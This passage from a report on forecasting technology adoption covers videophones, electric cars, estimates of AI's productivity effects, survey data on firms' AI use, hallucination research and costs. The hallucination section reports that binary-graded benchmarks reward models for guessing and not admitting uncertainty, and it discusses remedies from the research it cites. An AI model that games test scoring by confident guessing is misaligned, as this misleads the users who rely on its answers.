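People who know an industry well can also expect adoption too soon. Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that official roadmaps usually predicted that new lithography tools would become mainstream in three to five years. More often than not, the tools took twice as long, and many were never widely adopted. A forecaster who had assumed for five years that the missing resist would hold back DUV 248 would have been more accurate than such a roadmap.

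### Videophones

The five questions come from cases with known outcomes, so they should also work on a case that wasn't used to write them. AT&T began selling the Picturephone, a telephone with a small black-and-white screen, in Pittsburgh in 1970. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, the company predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980. After a year there were 33 sets in the city, and in 1973 AT&T gave up on selling it nationwide.

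AT&T had dismissed doubts with the second bad argument Evans describes. Utley's *The Perils Of Market Research* quotes a 1968 speech in which the president of Bell Labs compared sceptics to the people who had doubted Alexander Graham Bell's telephone.

A forecaster who had asked the five questions in 1970 would have got mixed answers. AT&T ran the network and spent about $500 million on the project, so it had the power and the motive to remove frictions. But a video call used about 300 times as much transmission capacity as a voice call and needed extra wires and amplifiers. A set was also useless unless the other person had one. In surveys, 29 per cent of businesses said they might pay $60 to $80 a month, but few customers bought a set.

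The strongest objection to AT&T's Picturephone was that people didn't want to be seen. In *Anatomy of a failure* (1992), Noll concluded that most customers had little need for the service and that its failure had little to do with technology or cost. Noll, who had worked at AT&T, used to ask lecture audiences about it. *The PicturePhone* (NYU Poly Archives) reports that some people wanted to see the person they were calling, almost nobody wanted to be seen, and several would have paid extra not to have video. *The Videophone* (Ackerman, Chen and colleagues, 1992) describes AT&T tests in which people let the phone ring 11 times on average while they fixed their hair and tidied their desks.

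So the questions suggest that this friction would last, and it did for about thirty years. AT&T's colour VideoPhone, which cost about $1,500, flopped in 1992. *Distance Multimedia* (2008) recalls a 1996 book's prediction that videoconferencing would become mainstream by the end of the decade, and comments "How wrong!"

Video calls are now part of everyday life, and Digital Trends names Zoom, Skype and FaceTime among the services that made them so. A forecaster who concluded in 1992 that people would never want to be seen would have been right for a decade or more and then wrong. Noll seems to have underrated the other frictions. *Our love affair with the videophone* cites a study by Schnaars and Wymbs, who blamed cost, a weak economy, a lack of need and the fact that nobody else had a videophone. Once ordinary phones and laptops had cameras and a video call cost nothing extra, most of those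 reasons disappeared. Many people may still dislike being seen, but they put up with it for meetings or to see their family.

Ackerman and colleagues did better by treating the frictions separately. They considered price and picture quality the most critical, and saw that better pictures would need better phone lines. They also identified deaf and hard-of-hearing people, who could sign or lip-read over video, as likely early users. But they did not commit to an outcome, because their four scenarios for 2002 covered every combination of limited and widespread use at home and at work. Elon University records a bolder forecast by the internet pioneer Larry Roberts, who projected in 1992 that video conferencing would not be appreciable until 2005. Roberts expected the frictions to fade slowly, and was much closer than the people who expected success within a few years.

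The result also depends on whether the forecast is about one product or a whole class of products. A single product is more likely to fail, because the class fails only if every product in it does. *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services* explains this with the Picturephone, which failed although video calling did not.

### Electric cars

The questions work better on electric cars. In 2011 President Barack Obama predicted a million plug-in cars on American roads by 2015, but by then there were about 280,000. Batteries were getting cheaper and carmakers had a reason to keep improving them, so the main frictions looked likely to ease. But most models could go only a few dozen miles on a charge, public chargers were scarce, and petrol cars were still improving. Adner and Kapoor's results suggest that such a technology will spread slowly. Some customers were tolerant, however, and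 in Bain's research electric-car owners accepted paying an average of about $4,000 more than for a petrol car.

A forecaster would therefore have expected, correctly, that the frictions would fade but not within four years. By 2024 plug-in models made up more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide, according to the International Energy Agency. However, the case is not a fully independent test of Adner and Kapoor's theory, because they used electric cars to illustrate it.

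### How much to trust the questions

Questions drawn from past cases may fit those cases too well. Five yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations of answers, which is roughly the number of past frictions the questions were drawn from. Someone could therefore use five such questions to sort almost any set of past outcomes and still be unable to predict new ones.

Knowing the outcome also affects whether people call a friction a preference or a product defect. Because e-books stalled, it seems natural to call the love of paper a preference. If e-books had overtaken print in 2018, as PwC forecast, people would probably blame the same reluctance on defects in early e-readers. The dislike of being seen on video calls also looked like a clear preference before the calls became common.

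Someone could test the questions properly by answering them for technologies whose future is uncertain, publishing dated answers, and scoring them later, as Rodney Brooks does with predictions about driverless cars. Until then, the question about preference deserves the least trust, and the questions about measured improvement and complements deserve the most, because a forecaster can check those answers against published costs and what users need to buy.

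## What do forecasts of AI's spread assume about its present frictions?

Some forecasts of AI's spread express their assumption about a friction as a single number in a formula, so we can change that number and see how much the forecast changes.

### Acemoglu's three numbers

The best-known cautious forecast comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 0.66 per cent over ten years. His first draft put the figure at 0.71 per cent, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

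The method relies on Hulten's theorem, which implies that the gain from making some tasks cheaper is roughly their share of the economy multiplied by the saving on them. If tasks worth 5 per cent of GDP become 10 per cent cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.5 per cent. Acemoglu's calculation has three inputs:

19.9% of tasks exposed to AI × 23% of those worth automating × 14.4% average saving = 0.66%

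To estimate the share of the economy exposed to AI, Acemoglu used work by Eloundou and colleagues, who had the language model GPT-4 classify 19,265 work tasks by how much of each AI could do. He counted a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of it. Weighted by wages, the exposed tasks made up about a fifth of the economy.

The saving comes from experiments with early tools built on language models. People using ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40 per cent faster, and customer-service workers with an AI assistant resolved problems about 14 per cent faster. The average of the two is 27 per cent, which Acemoglu reduced to 14.4 per cent because labour is only part of what a task costs. The average excludes a third experiment, in which programmers worked 55.8 per cent faster.

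The exposed share in Acemoglu's forecast partly accounts for software that nobody had yet built on top of language models, but the saving doesn't account for better models. The 23 per cent figure is where the forecast depends most plainly on a friction.

### Where the 23 per cent comes from

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied which visual tasks firms could automate with computer vision (AI that interprets images) for less than they pay workers to do them. One example is a bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, but in the study's main case the system costs $1,765,000 in engineering to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, so automating them would cost more than it saves. Across the American economy, only 23 per cent of the wages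 firms paid for visual tasks went to tasks worth automating.

Svanberg and colleagues give the 23 per cent figure as the share "at today's costs", using wages from 2022 and cloud-computing prices from April 2023. Their model lets computing get 22 per cent cheaper each year, but only during the five-year life of a system that the firm builds now. Acemoglu makes the constant-friction assumption in one line of his paper, where he describes the same 23 per cent as the share of tasks that firms could profitably automate within ten years.

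Acemoglu explains in a footnote that the main estimate leaves out projections of falling costs because, when other inputs become bottlenecks, doubling the power of computer chips does not halve the cost of a whole system. That is a good reason to expect system costs to fall more slowly than chip prices, but not to expect them to stay flat for ten years.

Svanberg and colleagues simulated several rates of decline in the cost of AI systems. If the cost falls by 50 per cent a year, about half of visual tasks become worth automating by 2026, but if it falls by 10 per cent a year, the share is still below half in 2042. The table uses other shares from their study in Acemoglu's formula and keeps the other two inputs unchanged.

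| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | What would have to be true | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | Costs stay as they were in 2023 | 0.66% |
| 33% | Engineering, data or accuracy requirements become much cheaper to meet | 0.95% |
| About 50% | Costs halve every year until 2026, or data and computing are free and engineering is minimal | 1.4% |
| 88% | One system does each task for the whole economy | 2.5% |
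| 100% | Cost never stops anyone | 2.9% |

Replacing 23 per cent with 50 per cent roughly doubles the forecast. These sums are approximate, because automating a task that has only just become worth automating saves almost nothing, while cheaper AI would also increase the saving on tasks already worth automating. Even so, the frozen cost explains only part of Acemoglu's caution. In the last row, where that friction is removed altogether, the formula still gives less than 3 per cent in ten years.

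In the study's tests, the price of cloud computing had little effect on the 23 per cent figure, while engineering, data and the required accuracy mattered more. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* likewise identifies the cost of adapting a system to each business as an obstacle. So the friction that Acemoglu's forecast holds constant is more the work of fitting AI to small, scattered jobs than the price of AI itself.

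Whether that work will get easier depends partly on whether language models need it. Svanberg and colleagues thought language carries over between settings much better than vision does, but that firms would still have to teach a model about their own products. They also doubted that suppliers could quickly sell one system to a whole industry, since firms resist change and guard their data. Because there was no equivalent estimate for other kinds of AI, Acemoglu applied the vision figure to language tasks as well, conceding that this was "not an innocuous step".

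### Harder tasks and missing channels

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 per cent may be too high. The experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have a clear measure of success. Many remaining tasks, such as deciding how to treat a patient with several illnesses, depend on context and have no agreed right answer. Acemoglu lowers the forecast to less than 0.53 per cent to allow for these tasks. The customer-service experiment offers some support, because the gains went mostly to less skilled workers and the best fifth did not improve.

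*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's economic effects but leaves the most important ones out of his formula, including new kinds of work. Acemoglu's paper notes that new tasks could raise productivity by more than savings on existing ones, but does not estimate their effect. The post's objection does not concern today's frictions, so someone could accept it and still believe that the 23 per cent will hold for a decade.

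*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) challenges the frozen inputs by dropping the 23 per cent and assuming that better models will cut the time a task takes by 8 per cent a year. In its experiments, workers with AI were already 1.81 times as productive as those without, and five more years of improvement would make them about 2.75 times as productive. The paper multiplies this 175.1 per cent gain by the 19.9 per cent of tasks that are exposed and by labour's 57 per cent share of costs, which gives about 20 per cent over ten years, thirty times Acemoglu's figure.

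Much of that difference comes from a mistake in applying the formula, which requires a cost saving, and a saving can't exceed 100 per cent. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast needs 64 per cent less time, and using that figure gives a gain of about 7 per cent. Putting the 23 per cent back reduces the gain to about 1.7 per cent, so the assumption about which tasks are worth automating still changes the answer more than fourfold.

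Nobody can yet score any of these forecasts. Acemoglu's implies a gain of less than 0.07 per cent a year, far too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity statistics.

### What firms expected to do

Forecasts of adoption over a few months are easier to check. Every two weeks the U.S. Census Bureau asks a large sample of American businesses whether they use AI and whether they expect to be using it in six months. Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared the two answers for 2023 to 2026. Adoption was at first slower than firms had expected, then briefly faster, and recently about as fast as they expected.

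| When firms were asked | What they expected six months later | What they then reported |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | Share using AI up by more than a quarter | Up by 14% |
| Start of 2025 | About 9% using AI | About 9% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Over 20% | Just over 21% |
| April 2026 | About 22% by autumn | About 25% |

The 2023 and late-2025 rows are from Highfill and Samuels, as reported by TechInformed. The 2025 row is from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note. The April expectation is from a summary of the survey published by the National Academies (2026), and the last outcome is from *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a December 2026 *Fortune* article.

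The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* finds that firms' expectations were on average within 2 percentage points of the outcome. That is a large error when so few firms use AI. Allen reports that the share of firms using it grew by 68 per cent, or 3.9 points, in the year to September 2025, from about 5.7 per cent. An error of 2 points would have been about a third of that starting share.

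The firms' answers did contain useful information about timing. The Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, noticed that expected use began to climb in August 2024 while actual use continued its earlier trend. Actual use picked up about six months later.

Adoption rose less smoothly in 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026 and that 22 per cent expected to be using it within six months. In April, both shares were about the same. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) likewise puts use between 17 and 20 per cent up to early May. The second-quarter figure of just over 21 per cent therefore seems to imply that use rose in May and June, unless Highfill and Samuels averaged the survey differently.

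The series also has a break. In November 2025 the bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about AI in any business function, which almost doubled reported use. Comparing expectations from the summer of 2025 with use the following winter would therefore wrongly suggest that firms had greatly underestimated their future use.

Firms know their own budgets, staff and rules, so their expectations already include a guess about how soon those frictions will ease. In 2023 they guessed too early, as Amara's law would suggest. Since then they have been about right or slightly too cautious. The errors were largest in the sectors where AI spread fastest, such as finance and professional services, which were still underestimating their own adoption at the end of 2025. But six months is too short to test the constant-friction assumption properly, because few frictions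 change much in that time.

### Forecasts of what AI can do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament with 169 participants, some of them subject experts and others *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The questions about AI concerned what systems would be able to do, not how many people would use them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probability each group had given to what happened.

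| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by a wide margin. But the same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

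Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the existing trend. The no-change rule did well because many questions were about rare events or things that move slowly. On the AI questions, it would have done worse than the superforecasters. Assuming no change can therefore work well for forecasting in general but poorly for a technology that is improving quickly.

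The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, from Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, quotes the institute's February 2026 summary of the survey. According to that summary, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment complained that the summary gave a very different picture from the full report. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were already statistically level with superforecasters. That falls short of beating them, but the 2028 forecast now looks late.

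People who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked the forecasts of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were nearly exact on two tests and too low on two others. On a fifth test, which involved fixing software bugs, the median forecast was 88 per cent and the best score was 80.9 per cent.

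Their forecast of spending was much worse. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey. But revenue also grew almost fivefold from the correct start of $6.4 billion, while the tripling that many expected would have brought it to only $19.2 billion.

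These forecasters were enthusiasts who extended a steep trend, so they probably did not assume that today's frictions would last. They got capability about right but still underestimated spending by nearly half. Spending reflects how heavily firms use AI as well as how many use it, so it can multiply while the share of firms using AI rises by only a few percentage points.

### Forecasts that expect frictions to fall fast

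The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives some of the earliest dates for advanced AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, all its authors judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 between 35 and 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

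Such a forecast treats unreliability as a friction that will soon ease, because AI will help to fix it. It holds political friction constant by assuming that governments and companies will not deliberately slow the work. The authors' earlier forecasts gave later dates, which they now judge too cautious, but the new dates have not yet arrived, so no outcome has confirmed that judgement. The forecast is about capability, so even if it comes true, an adoption forecaster will still have to estimate how long hospitals, banks and small firms take to use what the laboratories have built.

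Consultancies have usually estimated AI's economic value directly. In *Sizing the Prize* (2017), PwC forecast that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) put the value of 63 uses at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. PwC's date is four years away. McKinsey's total has no date, because it measures what the uses would be worth once firms had adopted them, so it can't prove too high or too low by any particular year, though readers may easily mistake it for a forecast. Svanberg and colleagues make a similar complaint about another McKinsey report from 2023, whose estimates of AI adoption ranged from 4 to 55 per cent.

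In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better than they could. Gary Hamel's *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026) contrasts this forecast with the American College of Radiology's description of staff shortages as the profession's biggest challenge in 2026. Hamel points out that, besides reading scans, radiologists plan treatment, talk to patients and colleagues, and take legal responsibility. AI did get better at recognising images, as Hinton predicted, but he wrongly assumed that this was all hospitals needed to replace radiologists.

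## Will AI's factual errors and unreliability go on limiting its use?

Two kinds of fault make people reluctant to rely on AI. One is the *hallucination*, a fluent false statement presented as fact, such as a wrong date of birth or a court case that never took place. The other is unreliability over long tasks, which affects *agents*, AI systems that carry out multi-step jobs by themselves. An agent can fail without stating anything false, for instance by fixing a software bug in one place and missing the same bug in another.

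### Why language models make things up

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The paper, most of whose authors work at OpenAI, attributes such answers to both stages of model training.

In the first stage, *pretraining*, a model learns from an enormous body of text which strings of words are likely. Spelling follows common patterns, so models rarely misspell. A person's birthday follows no pattern, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. A model that has not seen the date, or has seen it too rarely, can't work it out from anything else.

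Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model's error rate when it generates statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when it sorts an equal mix of true and false ones. Any language model can do this sorting, because you can label a statement true whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore produce false ones.

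The theory also predicts a minimum error rate for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong just after pretraining. The prediction is based on Alan Turing's method of estimating how much a sample has missed. If many things appear only once in a sample, there are probably many more that don't appear at all.

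Other errors come from weak models, and better models avoid them. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in the word "DEEPSEEK", partly because it processes text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

The second stage, *post-training*, turns the raw model into an assistant. Developers could use it to teach a model to admit ignorance, but they also want high scores on public tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can never lower the score. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth gave partial credit.

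Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to announce the penalty in the question. If you want an answer only when the model is more than *t* confident, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. For a threshold of 75 per cent, that is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, which seems to be a slip.) Now take a model that is 60 per cent sure of its answer:

- Without a penalty, guessing scores 0.6 on average and declining scores 0, so the model should guess.
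- With a penalty of 3, guessing scores 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6, so it should decline.

At 80 per cent confidence, the penalised guess scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and answering is worthwhile again.

At least one prominent index has since moved in this direction. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives factual accuracy a weight of 10 per cent in the testing firm's main index and the avoidance of wrong answers a separate weight of 5 per cent. If a model answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly and declines the rest, one more right answer adds 10 units to its score, while one wrong answer subtracts about 24, because the firm divides wrong answers by only the 21 per cent of questions that the model did not get right (5/0.21). Guessing therefore raises the score only when the model is more than about 70 per cent confident. However, the fact questions make up just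 15 per cent of the index, so developers still have plenty of conventional tests to optimise for.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

Several papers prove that hallucination is unavoidable, but each depends on assumptions that a commercial product doesn't have to satisfy, so they don't prove that the friction is permanent.

Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contains an earlier version of the birthday result. A calibrated model is like a weather forecaster whose predictions of a 70 per cent chance of rain are followed by rain about 70 per cent of the time. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, but post-training can push them away from it. A model that never made errors would have to be badly calibrated, but only in the sense that it would no longer imitate the training text faithfully, which few users would mind.

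The earlier paper also uses an unusual definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a statement counts as a fact in that framework if it belongs to the kind of text the model learned from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The framework also covers only text that a model generates without a question to answer.

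*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses the theory of computation to prove that models will sometimes hallucinate, which it defines as disagreeing with a correct answer that a computer could in principle work out. No model can learn every function that computers can compute, so any model used as a general problem solver must be wrong on some inputs. The proof doesn't show that it will be wrong often. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that a model may fail on infinitely many inputs, but argues that the chance of meeting one can be very small.

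*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Banerjee and colleagues that links detecting hallucinations to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can answer that question for every program, so no system can check every possible statement. Incomplete checking can still be useful, as newspaper fact-checking is.

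The most direct reply to all these proofs is that a system can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but hardly anyone would pay for it. The practical question is how often a system must decline to answer to be trustworthy. Search tools make this less often necessary, because a model can look up a birthday that it could never have inferred. But a model may still guess when the search finds nothing, and search tools don't help much with miscounted letters.

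### How often models get facts wrong now

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) measures both what a model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know. The questions cover business, law, health, the humanities, science and software. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and declining leaves the score unchanged.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the top score on the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12 per cent wrongly. It gave partial answers or none to the remaining 9 per cent, so more than half of the questions it did not get right received a false answer.

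Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4 per cent. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the responses that were not correct, so at most 4 per cent of all the model's answers were wrong, a third of Fable 5.2's share. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, came close behind the Gemini models with 8 per cent, presumably by declining to answer most of the time.

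Models improved quickly during 2026. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, the best accuracy was 57 per cent and the lowest hallucination rate was 17 per cent. The firm has since changed the questions, removing ones that had become too easy, so the rise to 79 per cent probably understates the improvement in accuracy. Anthropic also reports that hallucination is "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, though this is the company's assessment of its own model.

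These questions mostly test memory. At work, people often give a model the documents it needs, and the danger is that it misreports them. Artificial Analysis runs a legal test for this, with 120 tasks from 24 practice areas. Graders check each piece of work against its source documents, and it gets no credit if it contains even one important hallucination.

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief, in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca, that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Courts in several countries have since dealt with similar filings. Anyone with access to a legal database could have caught the invented cases in minutes, but a summary that misstates what a real case decided takes much longer to catch because someone has to read the case.

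### Long tasks

Small error rates add up over a long job. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and any mistake makes the whole job fail, its probability of completing 100 independent steps is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. For 69 steps, the probability is about 50 per cent.

That calculation doesn't account for error correction. A careful worker makes many mistakes but corrects most of them before anyone else notices. If the agent also corrects some of its own, only the remaining mistakes affect the result.

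| Share of mistakes the agent repairs | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 61% |
| Nine in ten | 90% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% |

Repairing nine mistakes in ten has the same effect as making one-tenth as many.

Coding agents don't seem to fail as often over many steps as a simple calculation of compounding errors predicts. On a benchmark of programming tasks from Kotlin, a programming language, updated in November 2026, one agent averaged 13 steps per task and completed 68.0 per cent of tasks, while another averaged 82 steps and completed 69.7 per cent. If every step carried the same independent risk, an agent that succeeded 68 per cent of the time over 13 steps would succeed only about 9 per cent of the time over 82. The two agents used different models, so the comparison is rough, but many of the extra steps were probably checks and repairs. Software suits this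 way of working because an agent can run the program and see whether it fails.

Repeating a task shows whether failures are a matter of luck. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) describes a method in which researchers run each task five times and cause faults in the agent's tools to see whether it copes. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested 17 models three times on each of 21 tasks in Rails, a system for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs. Three of its five failures were on one task, which it failed every time. The other two were on tasks that it solved in another attempt, so a user who noticed the failure could have tried again.

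Other tests require more than working code. The coding company Cognition asked experienced maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, to write tasks and grading rules for their own projects. In one example from *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. It used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but the warning would have split in two if anyone later changed the function. Under the maintainer's rules, this was a reason to reject the model's change.

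Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks, stricter rules and short, informal instructions, so the agent must infer much of what the maintainer wants. For instance, it must fix every copy of a bug even if the instructions mention only one. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch in October, 45.5 per cent. Two weeks later Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1 per cent for Fable 5.2.

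A change that breaks any essential rule scores zero, and an acceptable one scores up to 100 per cent depending on its quality. The share of acceptable changes is therefore at least as high as the score, so by these rules a maintainer would merge about half of Fable 5.2's changes, or somewhat more. On a similar test by Snorkel AI, which sells evaluation services, the best models completed only 34.7 per cent of tasks with the correctness and taste expected of a senior engineer.

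### What an error costs

A tool that fails half the time can still save money. Suppose a task costs $40 when a person does it. An AI run costs $1, checking the output takes $12 worth of someone's time, and a person redoes the 15 per cent of outputs that fail the check. The average cost is $1 + $12 + (0.15 × $40) = $19, less than half the cost of doing the task by hand. If half the outputs failed, the average would be $33, which is still less than $40.

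The $1 is realistic for coding. The best agent on the Kotlin benchmark cost $0.84 per task, and Fable 5.1 cost about $1.19 per run on the Rails tasks. The other figures are invented, but we can keep them and put in the success rates from the tests.

| Test and best reported success rate | Share a person redoes | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Rails tasks, 92% | 8% | $16 |
| Kotlin benchmark, 75.3% | 25% | $23 |
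| FrontierCode 2.0, at least 49.1% | at most 51% | at most $33 |
| Senior SWE-bench (Snorkel AI), 34.7% | 65% | $39 |
| A person does every task | – | $40 |

A person would take longer on the harder tasks, so the true savings would differ from row to row. Under these assumptions, though, using the AI yields a net saving until about two-thirds of its work fails the check.

The result can change a lot if the checker misses some errors. If 2 per cent of the outputs contain a mistake that nobody notices, and each mistake costs $5,000, that adds 0.02 × $5,000 = $100 per task, and the total rises from $19 to $119. If each mistake cost $50, it would add only $1. At that 2 per cent rate, the AI stops saving money when an unnoticed mistake costs more than $1,050.

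People make unnoticed mistakes too. If the person in the example also made them 2 per cent of the time, the human cost would be $140 and the AI would be cheaper again, by $21. To remain cheaper, the AI's rate of unnoticed errors can exceed the person's by no more than $21/$5,000, or 0.42 percentage points. Few published tests show whether an AI is within that limit, because they count the errors that graders caught.

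The same sums show why admitting ignorance is valuable. When a model declines, a person does the work for $40. A false answer that nobody checks costs $5,000, so relying on an unchecked answer makes sense only if its chance of being wrong is below 0.8 per cent ($40/$5,000). If a mistake cost $80, the limit would be 50 per cent. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm, but consider this impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the user and the task.

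### Low-stakes and high-stakes work

For low-stakes uses, such as first drafts, ideas and code that automated tests will check, factual errors are a temporary friction and in many cases no longer limit use. Most of the questions that help separate fading frictions from lasting ones support this view. Measured errors fell quickly during 2026, and the impossibility proofs leave a lot of room for further improvement. Developers can make the improvements themselves and would profit from them. Errors are plainly a defect that nobody wants. Above all, users already tolerate them, because checking takes little effort and the mistakes that slip through do little harm. A forecaster who held today's error rates constant would probably underestimate depth of use more than the number of users, since each fall in the failure rate makes it worthwhile to hand over more tasks.

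In high-stakes uses, such as medical treatment, court filings and software that controls money or machinery, errors will probably still limit adoption in three years, so this friction is durable for a short forecast. The errors are shrinking just as fast, but they have much further to fall. With the figures above, a model whose unnoticed errors dropped from 2 per cent to 1 per cent would still cost $69 per task, more than a person who made no such errors. Progress also depends on things developers don't control, such as reliable ways to check the work, and rules on liability and licensing partly determine who pays for a mistake.

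Methods for checking AI's output could improve faster than the models do. A tool that compares every citation in a brief with a legal database would have caught the invented citations in the Avianca case at almost no cost. Similar tools would make errors tolerable in one task after another, so this friction may well fade within ten years for work that someone can verify piece by piece. That is less certain for the complicated medical decisions that Acemoglu mentioned, because it can take months to learn whether a treatment was right.

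A firm can use AI heavily in high-stakes work and still need a person to review every result. In that case, errors would add to the hours spent on review but would not lower adoption figures.

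## Will the cost of running AI go on limiting its use?

A coding agent can now finish a small programming task for about a dollar, often less than a firm pays someone to check the result. Yet in 2026 some large companies began limiting how much AI their staff could use because the bills had grown quickly.

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, chunks that are usually a word or part of a word. *Inference* means running a trained model to produce an answer, and providers usually charge for it by the million tokens. Three measures of its cost often move in different directions:

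- The *price per token* is what a provider charges for a particular model.
- The *price for fixed ability* is the cheapest way to buy a given level of performance, such as a certain exam score, from any model.
- The *cost per task* is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses to finish a job.

Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 100,000 tokens on a task, so the task costs $1. A year later, a better model costs only $1 per million tokens, but it works for longer and uses 2 million. The task now costs $2, even though the price per token has fallen tenfold. If the old result was good enough, though, a small new model might produce it with 100,000 tokens for 10 cents.

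### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

Epoch AI tracked how much it cost to match earlier models' scores on six tests. In March 2023 GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and answered 33 per cent of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly. By December 2024 Phi 4, a much smaller model, answered 53 per cent correctly at 12 cents per million tokens. The price of matching GPT-4 on those questions fell 40-fold a year. For other tests and scores, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

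Those figures cover April 2023 to March 2025 and are probably too high for forecasting. They compare prices per token, so they leave out the extra tokens that newer models use to reason before answering. Some models may also have done well because their training data included the test questions.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a newer estimate, that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025 the model o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In December GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

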